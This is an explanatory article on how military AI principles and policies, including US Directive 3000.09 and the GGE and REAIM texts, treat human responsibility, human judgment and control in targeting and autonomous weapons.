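# Human responsibility and appropriate human involvement in military AI principles

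## How AI enters targeting decisions, and the terms the rules use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, complete an attack after launch. Since 2012 governments and alliances have responded with directives for their own troops and principle sets, which are published lists of commitments on military AI that usually have no legal force. Most of these texts state that humans remain responsible for what the systems do, and that human involvement (any part people play in designing, authorizing, using or supervising a system) must be appropriate to the case.

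Governments disagree about what human involvement is appropriate and use different terms for it. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that varies with the system, the mission and the setting. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand what a weapon does and be able to limit it. Negotiators in Geneva used "context-appropriate human judgment and control" until mid-2026. All three phrases concern decisions people make at particular moments in an attack.

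### The steps of an attack

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense (2018) explains each step in its joint targeting doctrine. The department has revised the doctrine at least twice since then, but the 2018 edition is the newest available to the public. Italy describes nearly the same sequence in a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, with an "exploit" step before the assessment.

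Suppose a force is looking for a mobile rocket launcher. In the find step, an aircraft, radar receiver or patrol picks up something that might be the launcher. Staff then decide whether to pursue it, keep watching, discard it or add it to the list of things nobody may strike. Software can search far more video and signals than analysts can, and mark anything that resembles a launcher. People still decide what to look for and whether a detection deserves more attention.

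Staff fix the target by turning more sensors on it until they have a precise location and a positive identification. AI can check whether reports from several sensors agree. The Pentagon foresees this use in an unpublished 2026 revision of the doctrine, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Somebody has to accept the identification, and an error at this point, such as mistaking a drilling truck for a launcher, carries into every later step.

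Tracking involves less judgment. Image recognition can follow a moving vehicle, but if the sensors lose it, for example in a tunnel, staff will probably have to repeat the fix. A person must be satisfied that the vehicle leaving the tunnel is the one that went in.

Most of the legal and military judgment happens in the step called "target". Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force) and the lists of restricted sites. They estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, choose a suitable weapon and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve it. AI can supply nearly all the inputs, from the priority ranking to the damage estimate. The person with that authority judges whether the expected harm is acceptable and decides whether to approve the recommendation.

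During the engagement, a commander orders a unit or aircraft to attack, and those involved keep checking the identification in case the situation changes. Software may time the shot and steer the munition in its last seconds, but people decide whether to give the order and, while there is still a data link and enough time, whether to call off the attack. In the assessment afterward, image comparison can help show whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and a person decides whether to strike again.

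The whole sequence can be very short. In 2018 the department already expected that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons might complete it with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process", and it advised commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance for urgent targets. AI shortens the sequence further. In the revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, Bloomberg News found a passage on the future of targeting that describes a planned move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is currently always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

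### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is an example. Its crew launches it toward an area, where it detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters without anyone having picked out the particular radar. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the US law and policy site Just Security, classes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under this definition, so autonomy in this sense is decades old and does not depend on modern AI. The news outlet Anews explains that such weapons differ from others because the operator may not know precisely which target the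 weapon will strike, or when and where.

When a military uses a decision support system, people still carry out the attack. For example, a program might analyze drone footage and intercepted calls overnight and give an officer a ranked list of forty buildings, each scored for the likelihood that it holds weapons. The officer chooses from the list, a commander approves the choice, and a pilot drops the bomb. The program's output may have determined which buildings anyone looked at.

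A large class of weapons, including homing missiles, falls between these. The Pentagon calls them semi-autonomous, meaning they are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person still selected the targets.

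Diplomats draw a similar line in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) characterizes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet this description if an operator set the target's parameters. According to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript of the group's last session in 2026, the chair recorded an understanding that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The US category of semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on intended use. A drone that can choose its own targets, but which its army operates only with a person's approval for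 each attack, could therefore count as semi-autonomous under the US definition and autonomous under the GGE's.

Rules of this kind can miss decision support because they apply to weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers software that cues targets to an operator if the software is part of a weapon, because it lists cueing among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. It may not cover the same software on a headquarters server. The Geneva characterization has a similar limit because it describes systems that engage targets, and software that only recommends buildings to strike does not engage them. When software falls outside the directive, the law of armed conflict still governs any resulting strike, and the Pentagon's general AI principles of 2020 still cover the software. But the directive's own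 duties do not apply, including realistic testing against an enemy's countermeasures and a design that allows human judgment over the use of force.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand sorts weapon systems by a person's role in firing. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks unsupervised. As Just Security notes, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" is closest to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The usual example of a system with a human on the loop is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since an attack may leave no time to approve each shot. The Pentagon exempts several such defensive uses, against objects rather than people, from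 the senior review it otherwise requires for autonomous weapons.

The labels describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself, so a change in procedure could move the same drone from one category to another. Anduril, a US defense company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator "in the loop".

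None of the labels measures how well the person judges. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a strike from a screen is in the loop. A commander who has studied a radar site for a day, knows that no civilians live near it, and launches a Harpy-type weapon with limits on time and area is out of the loop after launch, but may well have exercised more judgment. The officer is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

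A better description must include what the person knows and can do. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025), from a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency by three capacities: to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. A person can be in the loop without having any of these capacities. The experts the project consulted warned against reducing human decisions to a veto or a nominal approval.

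### Three rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, determines what the judgment must cover. Three of its rules apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The attacker has to determine whether a person or thing is a lawful target at that place and time. Much of the answer depends on the fix step of the targeting cycle.

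Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for weighing the expected harm against the advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying a launcher beside it depends on the commander's plans, which may change within the hour.

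Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm, giving warning where circumstances permit, and canceling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfill with a weapon that nobody can recall.

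### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, accountability and legal liability mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably when an attack goes wrong. Responsibility means having a duty, or being the one to whom an act and its results are attributed. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Legal liability, which is narrower, means that a court or another legal authority imposes a penalty or an obligation to compensate once someone has shown that the conditions of a particular rule are met. For crimes, those conditions usually include what the accused knew or intended.

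Suppose one of the forty buildings on the list was a working clinic. The commander who approved the strike was responsible for it. The commander is also accountable if an inquiry can question him or her and end his or her career. A criminal court might still acquit the commander if he or she honestly believed that the building held weapons. Writers use the term "accountability gap" for cases where nobody can fairly or lawfully be held to account for a wrongful harm.

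Official texts are mostly about responsibility. Bloomberg News reports that under the 2026 targeting doctrine, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, welcomes the Geneva draft's recognition that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Such provisions rule out blaming the software, but they do not by themselves establish a tribunal or make any particular officer guilty.

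### What legal force the texts have

A voluntary principle is a public promise. A government that breaks it may face criticism at home and from allies, but no court can enforce it, and the government can withdraw it. A military directive is binding, but only within the institution that issues it. Pentagon personnel must follow Directive 3000.09, but other states have no legal claim under it, and the US government can rewrite it. The legal commentary *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

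A treaty rule binds the states that have joined the treaty. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest written version of the three rules on attack, but neither the United States nor Turkey is a party to the Protocol. Customary law arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind states that have not joined a treaty. The three rules are widely accepted as customary law in their basic form, although states dispute the details.

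Turkey showed why the difference matters to governments at the final GGE session. Its delegate accepted paragraphs containing "must" only as far as each state's existing obligations go, and denied that Turkey's consent acknowledged them as settled customary law (United Nations, 2026). The group's mandate, which the chair read out, had left the instrument's legal status open: members were to formulate elements "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026). They reached consensus on such elements in 2026. In November, the CCW's review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

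The main texts follow by date. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of international summits.

| Date | Text | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2012 | US Directive 3000.09, first version | Binding within the Department of Defense; replaced in 2023 |
| 2019 | GGE's eleven guiding principles | Not legally binding |
| February 21, 2020 | US Department of Defense AI Ethical Principles | Internal department policy |
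| October 2021 | NATO Principles of Responsible Use | Not legally binding |
| January 25, 2023 | US Directive 3000.09, reissued | Binding within the Department of Defense |
| 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Not legally binding |
| 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Not legally binding |
| 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Not legally binding |
| April 2026 | US joint targeting doctrine, revised | Internal military doctrine, unpublished |
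| June 5, 2026 | US National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Binding within the US executive branch |
| September 2026 | GGE final report | Consensus report, not legally binding |
| October 2026 | UN General Assembly First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Recommendation, not legally binding |
| November 2026 | CCW review conference mandate for 2027 and 2028 | Procedural decision; creates no rules on weapons |

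## What the principles say about human responsibility

Since 2019, governments have repeatedly agreed that people remain responsible for what military AI does. Their principles differ in the duties they set, the people they apply to, and the strength of their verbs, which range from "must" to "encourage".

The oldest of the international texts is the GGE's list of eleven Guiding Principles, annexed to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Under the US Department of Defense's five AI Ethical Principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Goussac and Boulanin, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). NATO kept its Principles of Responsible Use when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The US government issued the Political Declaration in February 2023 and a reworded version that November.

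The REAIM summits produced the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The UN General Assembly addressed the subject in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), and again a year later in resolution 80/58.

| Text | Who is responsible | For what | At which stage | Human involvement asked for | Verb |
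|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE Guiding Principles, 2019 | Humans, within a chain of command | Decisions on the use of weapons | Whole life cycle | Interaction between people and machine that keeps use lawful | "must" |
| US AI Ethical Principles, 2020 | Department personnel | AI capabilities | Development, deployment and use | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | "will" |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Humans, not further specified | AI applications | Development and use | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | "will", "shall" |
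| Political Declaration, February 2023 | A human chain of command | Military use of AI | Development, deployment and use | Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment | "should" |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | A human chain of command | Military use of AI | Development, deployment and use | Appropriate care | "should" |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Humans | Decisions made with AI | Use | Human oversight | "will work to ensure" |
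| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Humans | Use and effects of AI | Development, deployment and use | Appropriate human involvement | "needs to be" |
| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | The clause names nobody | "Responsible application" of AI | Whole life cycle | "Human-centric, accountable" AI | "stressing" |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | States and individuals | Decisions, including omissions | Whole life cycle | Involvement suited to a list of factors | "ensure", "should", "encourage" |

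Several of these verbs are weaker than they look because an opening sentence qualifies everything listed beneath it. The GGE's "must" is the firmest word in the table, but the group affirmed its principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Article 36, a British organization that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, stressed in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that the principles were meant to guide the group's further work, not to be its result.

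The Seoul text invites governments, companies and universities to "acknowledge" that humans remain responsible. The A Coruña paragraph that begins with "Ensure" is also part of a list of invitations. The Political Declaration uses the mildest verb, "should", but its final version adds that endorsing states "will" implement its measures, which is a more direct promise than anything in the summit texts.

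In Resolution 80/58, the UN General Assembly treated the norms as unfinished. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly decided to convene informal exchanges in Geneva, where states would discuss, among other things, "existing and emerging normative proposals".

Goussac and Boulanin, who compared nine national and international texts for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, conclude that every framework emphasizes human responsibility. That fairly describes the frameworks' aim, but their wording varies. The Political Declaration, for example, implies that humans remain responsible but does not state it. It calls for military use of AI to be accountable, including through "a responsible human chain of command and control".

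### Responsibility cannot pass to a machine

Under the GGE's principle (b), humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Seoul text is broader, stating that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" in any military use of AI or for its effects. The A Coruña text drops the verb "transfer" and says that states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility. The Hague text and the Political Declaration have no such clause.

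Under the clause, a government cannot simply blame the software. If a program put a clinic on a target list and a pilot bombed it, the government cannot argue that no one was responsible for the strike.

The clause also rules out a mistake that Article 36 found among some opponents of autonomous weapons, who argue that such a weapon will never be able to apply the rule of proportionality. The rule binds people, so these opponents assume the transfer to machines that the clause forbids. They could argue instead that a commander who does not know where a weapon will strike, or what stands near the target, cannot apply the rule. The GGE's principle (i) addresses the opponents' mistake by warning policymakers against treating these weapons as if they were human.

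These statements about human responsibility require little of a government, because the law of armed conflict already places its duties on people and on the parties to a conflict. Article 36 thought states could arguably take this point for granted. This probably helps explain why governments with opposite views on a treaty can all accept it.

The clause leaves open which human is responsible. An analyst at headquarters may have set the score above which a building appeared on the list. An officer picked the clinic from it, a commander approved the strike, an engineer had chosen the training data, and an official had bought the software. All of them are human, so a state complies with the clause whichever of them it blames. Goussac and Boulanin point out that a state buying such systems still has to decide how to divide responsibility between developers and users, and how to manage liability,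 if it wants to carry out the principle.

The clause also omits the body to which the responsible person must answer, which could be a superior officer, a military court, a parliament or an international tribunal. The GGE's principle (d) refers to "applicable international law" on this point, which leaves the matter to existing courts and procedures. No text in the table specifies a penalty, so either a reprimand or a prison sentence would satisfy the wording.

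Article 36 also worried that commanders could be accountable for outcomes for which they were not reasonably responsible. For example, a defense ministry might authorize a weapon to search a very large area for many hours, and the weapon might kill people whom the commander had no way of knowing about. The chain of command makes the commander accountable for those deaths, which seems unfair even though nobody has transferred responsibility to a machine. The organization feared that armed forces would get used to such cases, and that responsibility would be spread so widely through the bureaucracy that no one held it.

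*Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records that delegations reaffirmed human responsibility for decisions on the use of force but held "divergent views" on whether autonomy could create an accountability gap. The A Coruña text comes closer to acknowledging the possibility, since it asks states to avoid creating such gaps.

### What "human-centric" adds

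The first condition on Seoul's list for responsible military AI is that applications "should be ethical and human-centric". The drafters did not define "human-centric". In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly listed it as one of five qualities of responsible AI, alongside "accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy", also without defining it.

The term "human-centric" has at least two plausible meanings. It may refer to the people in charge of a system, who should keep control of the decisions, or to the people the system affects, such as civilians near a target and soldiers who depend on its output. A targeting program that reduced civilian deaths while running almost unsupervised would be human-centric in the second sense but not the first.

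The Seoul Blueprint says that systems must be "human-centric" but doesn't specify what a ministry would have to do differently as a result. The term could refer to the people in charge of a system, in which case it repeats the Blueprint's clauses on human responsibility and human involvement, or to the people affected by it, in which case it adds a concern that those clauses lack. Goussac and Boulanin's comparison puts effects on humans and the human role under separate headings.

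In 2019 many GGE delegations also used a similar phrase, "human-centred focus", to mean that negotiations should discuss what people do when force is used and spend less time on the technical features of weapons. So the term expresses an attitude but adds no identifiable duty. The A Coruña text omits it, yet is the most specific of the summit texts about what people must do.

### When human involvement is appropriate

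Paragraph 9(e) of the Seoul Blueprint asks for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". This wording mentions both judgment, the American standard, and control, the term campaigners use, but asks only for measures that relate to them. A training course on targeting law, for example, relates to human control over force without giving anyone control over a particular attack. The Blueprint also contains no guidance on what would make involvement appropriate in one case and inadequate in another.

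Paragraph 12 of the REAIM text from A Coruña goes some way toward supplying it. The "nature and degree" of human involvement should take account of:

- the operational context;
- the function that the system performs;
- its technical characteristics and capabilities;
- human factors such as training and fatigue;
- the risks and benefits involved.

The list is open-ended, and parts of it had appeared earlier. The GGE's principle (c) named the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The list adds the function and the balance of risks and benefits. At The Hague, states had asked for human oversight that accounts for people's limits of "time and capacities", which is close to the later point about fatigue.

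The same paragraph begins with the principle that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Earlier texts covered such software in more general terms. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration applies to decision support as well as to weapons, and also to payroll and recruitment systems. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. The Seoul text listed decision support for combat operations among the uses that might deserve particular attention. The A Coruña drafters gave decision support its own standard, which matters because rules written for weapons may not cover it.

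Suppose a program gives an officer a ranked list of forty buildings. Under paragraph 12, the officer's superiors should consider whether the front has moved since the program collected its data, whether the program only sorts known sites or finds new ones, how often it has been wrong, how well they have trained the officer, how long the officer has been on shift, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. A staff that took these questions seriously would probably make fewer errors.

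The paragraph does not tell the superiors what to do with the answers. If the officer is exhausted, they could assign a second officer to check the list, or they could decide that the program is now more reliable than the officer and let it do more. People can cite the benefits to justify a quick strike or the risks to justify another hour of checks. The standard for decision support is also hard for an outsider to test. If the officer approves thirty-nine of the forty buildings, the program may have supported good judgment or replaced it, and an outsider could only tell which from a record of what the officer did before approving them.

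More human involvement is not always safer, which may be one reason drafters avoid specifying a fixed amount. Steene and Jenks give the example of a space rocket that has gone off course. An automatic self-destruct system can react much faster than a person who watches the flight and presses a button. This example counts against a single rule for all military AI, but it doesn't show that people should be less involved in choosing whom to attack, because the rocket system doesn't make that choice.

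Paragraphs 10 and 20 of the A Coruña text address who is accountable for these choices. Under paragraph 10, states and individuals remain accountable for decisions throughout a system's life cycle, including "both actions and omissions". Omissions include those of the officer who approved the list without opening the files behind it, and could include those of the official who installed the program without arranging any training. Setting the level of human involvement is also a decision in the life cycle, so somebody is accountable for that too.

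Paragraph 20 covers how to identify that person. It encourages clear chains of command so that individuals are responsible both for operations and for "relevant functions across the life cycles", and it suggests digital forensics, documentation and post-operation reviews. The three paragraphs belong together because a list of factors is of little use if no one has to explain how they applied it.

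The principles use weaker verbs for more practical measures. States are to "ensure" accountability, but only to "encourage" clear chains of command and "consider" the records an investigator would need.

### The clause on nuclear weapons

Many states have accepted a requirement for human control over the use of nuclear weapons that does not vary with context. The US government included it in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration, which the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced. The clause says states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, without qualifying that control as "appropriate". Because the clause includes "informing", it should also cover at least some of the warning and analysis on which a president or prime minister would act, as well as the launch order.

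The clause was gone by November 2023. Vergun's Pentagon news article, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, lists the ten final measures, and none mentions nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks comment on the final version paragraph by paragraph but don't discuss the omission.

The November version weakened other provisions besides dropping the nuclear clause. In February, relevant personnel were to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November version kept only "appropriate care" there, though it still mentioned judgment in the paragraph on training. Under the February text, states were also to build systems with the ability to disengage or deactivate, which became an example of a possible safeguard in November. Not every change weakened the text, since the November version added a reference to automation bias.

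REAIM's Seoul text repeated the nuclear clause almost word for word, in a paragraph on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It added that the clause did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The Hague summit had no such clause, and the A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons.

By then the UN General Assembly had addressed the matter separately in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. In this version human control applies to systems, while in the American and Seoul versions it applies to actions. A state could accept one and object to the other, for instance because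 it thinks automatic message routing needs no supervision as long as a person orders the launch.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia, the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals, opposed this resolution in committee. The US government voted against a text with a demand close to one it had drafted in 2023. Voting against the resolution does not prove that either country opposes every sentence in it.

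A fixed rule is probably easier to accept here than elsewhere. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare and are made by a few people at the top of a government, so the rule barely limits ordinary commanders. If a similar rule covered every shot a ship fires at incoming missiles, the ship could be sunk. Even the nuclear clause leaves its main terms undefined. None of the three versions defines control, and the American and Seoul versions do not list the "critical" actions.

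### Shared ground and disputed words

The texts have little in common beyond making people or states, never machines, responsible for military AI and covering design and procurement as well as the moment of attack. Apart from the nuclear clause, no text sets a minimum amount of human involvement.

States have asked for human judgment, control, oversight, involvement and care, and these are different demands. A crew that studies a radar site for a day before launching a Harpy-type weapon has exercised judgment, but whether it has control depends on what "control" means. Setting limits on time and area in advance might be enough, or the crew might need to be able to stop the weapon in flight. Oversight suggests that somebody is watching. Care describes how people behave and may involve no decision about a particular target.

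In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) could not agree on what "human control" meant. Many delegations argued that meaningful human control was necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict. Others doubted that the term was useful, because governments understood it differently and problems can arise even under full human control. Delegations also disagreed about real-time supervision, and some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow it. One view was that human judgment counts only if a person exercises it reasonably close in time to the attack, so a crew's study before launch would count for less the longer the weapon circled before attacking.

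The word "appropriate" has caused less argument than "control", and governments now use it to describe judgment, care, involvement and safeguards. None of the international texts specifies who decides what is appropriate.

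## The view that each state should judge how much human involvement is appropriate

The US government holds that each state should decide how much human involvement is appropriate, within the limits of the law of armed conflict. Russia and India want much the same freedom, and China would give up very little of it. The American position is the most developed, because the Pentagon has had an internal policy on this since 2012 and US delegates have explained their reasons to the GGE at length.

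### The case for a flexible standard

Supporters of this view argue that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already require human judgment in every attack. The United States (2019) told the GGE that existing IHL "provides a comprehensive framework to govern the use of autonomy in weapon systems". Supporters reason that an attack is already unlawful if the commander cannot make the required judgments with a given weapon in a given place, so a further rule about control would only forbid lawful attacks.

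A person can make the legal assessment beforehand and leave the weapon to carry it out, so the weapon itself does not have to understand the law. A US working paper for the GGE, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), gives two examples. An army could program a weapon to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, which would resemble shelling the complex with artillery because all of it is a military objective. It could also program a weapon to look for radar frequencies that civilian objects generally do not emit.

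US officials describe the aim as making weapons do what commanders and operators intend. By that measure, an attack can go wrong even when the weapon hits an authorized target. For example, if the two sides agree on a cease-fire after the launch and the weapon strikes anyway, the Pentagon counts the strike as an "unintended engagement".

Supporters of this view also argue that no single amount of human involvement suits every attack. The 2018 paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level can differ between weapons, between war at sea and war on land, and even between two functions of the same weapon. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations exercises little judgment. Automating basic tasks might give another operator time to understand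 the wider situation and judge better.

The paper's example of automation that takes control away is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. This system and the self-destruct system on a space rocket are weak guides to targeting because neither chooses whom to attack.

Finally, a fixed rule could lead to more deaths. The Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship defense system and the Patriot air defense system can all strike incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make them far less useful against a large salvo. The US government also expects fixed standards to become outdated. A weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might spare more civilians than the alternatives once technology improves, but a treaty banning it would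 leave armies with the cruder weapons.

US delegates also regularly warn that fixed standards would handicap armies that obey them against enemies that do not, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point. The same is true of almost any rule of war, including those the United States accepts, so this argument is weak by itself. The argument about missile defense is much stronger, because in that case a fixed rule would clearly conflict with a lawful, useful defense.

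### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, after a working group studied how the department used autonomy in its weapons. It reissued the directive on January 25, 2023, largely because its own rules require it to renew, update or cancel directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", as Breaking Defense reported. The new version added the department's AI principles, a flowchart and a permanent working group to advise officials on reviews.

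Parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply because President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was worried a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit human judgment.

The directive's main rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule covers the weapon's design, and a separate provision covers the care that people must take when they use it. The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

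The definitions depend on what a weapon does, regardless of how sophisticated its software is. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that the main issue is whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, and that technical criteria might soon be obsolete. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists permitted uses of autonomous functions, including attacks on specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

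The department uses testing to achieve much of what other governments would seek through a rule about control. It must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further input from an operator. The directive requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not to reduce the risk as far as possible.

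Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it for operational use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these approvals are in addition to the standard weapons review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
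| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the system, its interfaces and the training have shown that people can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from what the officials already approved. Horowitz pointed out in 2023 that the approval process does not cover early research and field experiments.

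Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
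- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

The third exemption, new in 2023, could be broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "almost any weapon could be construed as 'defending'" a drone in enemy territory. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic gun to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire on them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

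In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Any of the four officials who conduct them may ask for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for waivers. The waiver clause covers only the senior reviews. A weapon that skipped them would still have to meet the design standard and testing rules and pass the ordinary legal review, which are in other sections.

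### No ban, and no general duty to override

Directive 3000.09 sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. Horowitz said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Mary Wareham of Stop Killer Robots made the same point as a criticism, saying that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and made such weapons easier to develop.

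The directive also does not require a human in the loop. The senior reviews exist so that officials can approve some weapons that attack without one. When the Pentagon assured Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, it was describing current practice, which the directive would allow it to change.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains no general requirement that humans be able to intervene in individual attacks, but some secondary accounts describe a stricter policy. The Lieber Institute's commentary claims that in practice commanders and operators must keep the ability to "intervene in, and override system functions when necessary". AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarizes the directive as including "requirements that humans be able to intervene" if a weapon begins to behave in unintended ways.

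One subclass, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, is defined partly by an operator's ability to step in and stop an attack. The wider definition of an autonomous weapon system "includes, but is not limited to" that subclass, so other autonomous weapons may lack this ability. Designers still have a strong reason to provide it, because two of the exemptions from senior review depend on it. But the supervisor may be far away. Breaking Defense noted that the 2023 text exempts some networked defenses whose weapons are not at the base they protect. It added that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and its supervisor could no longer see what was happening.

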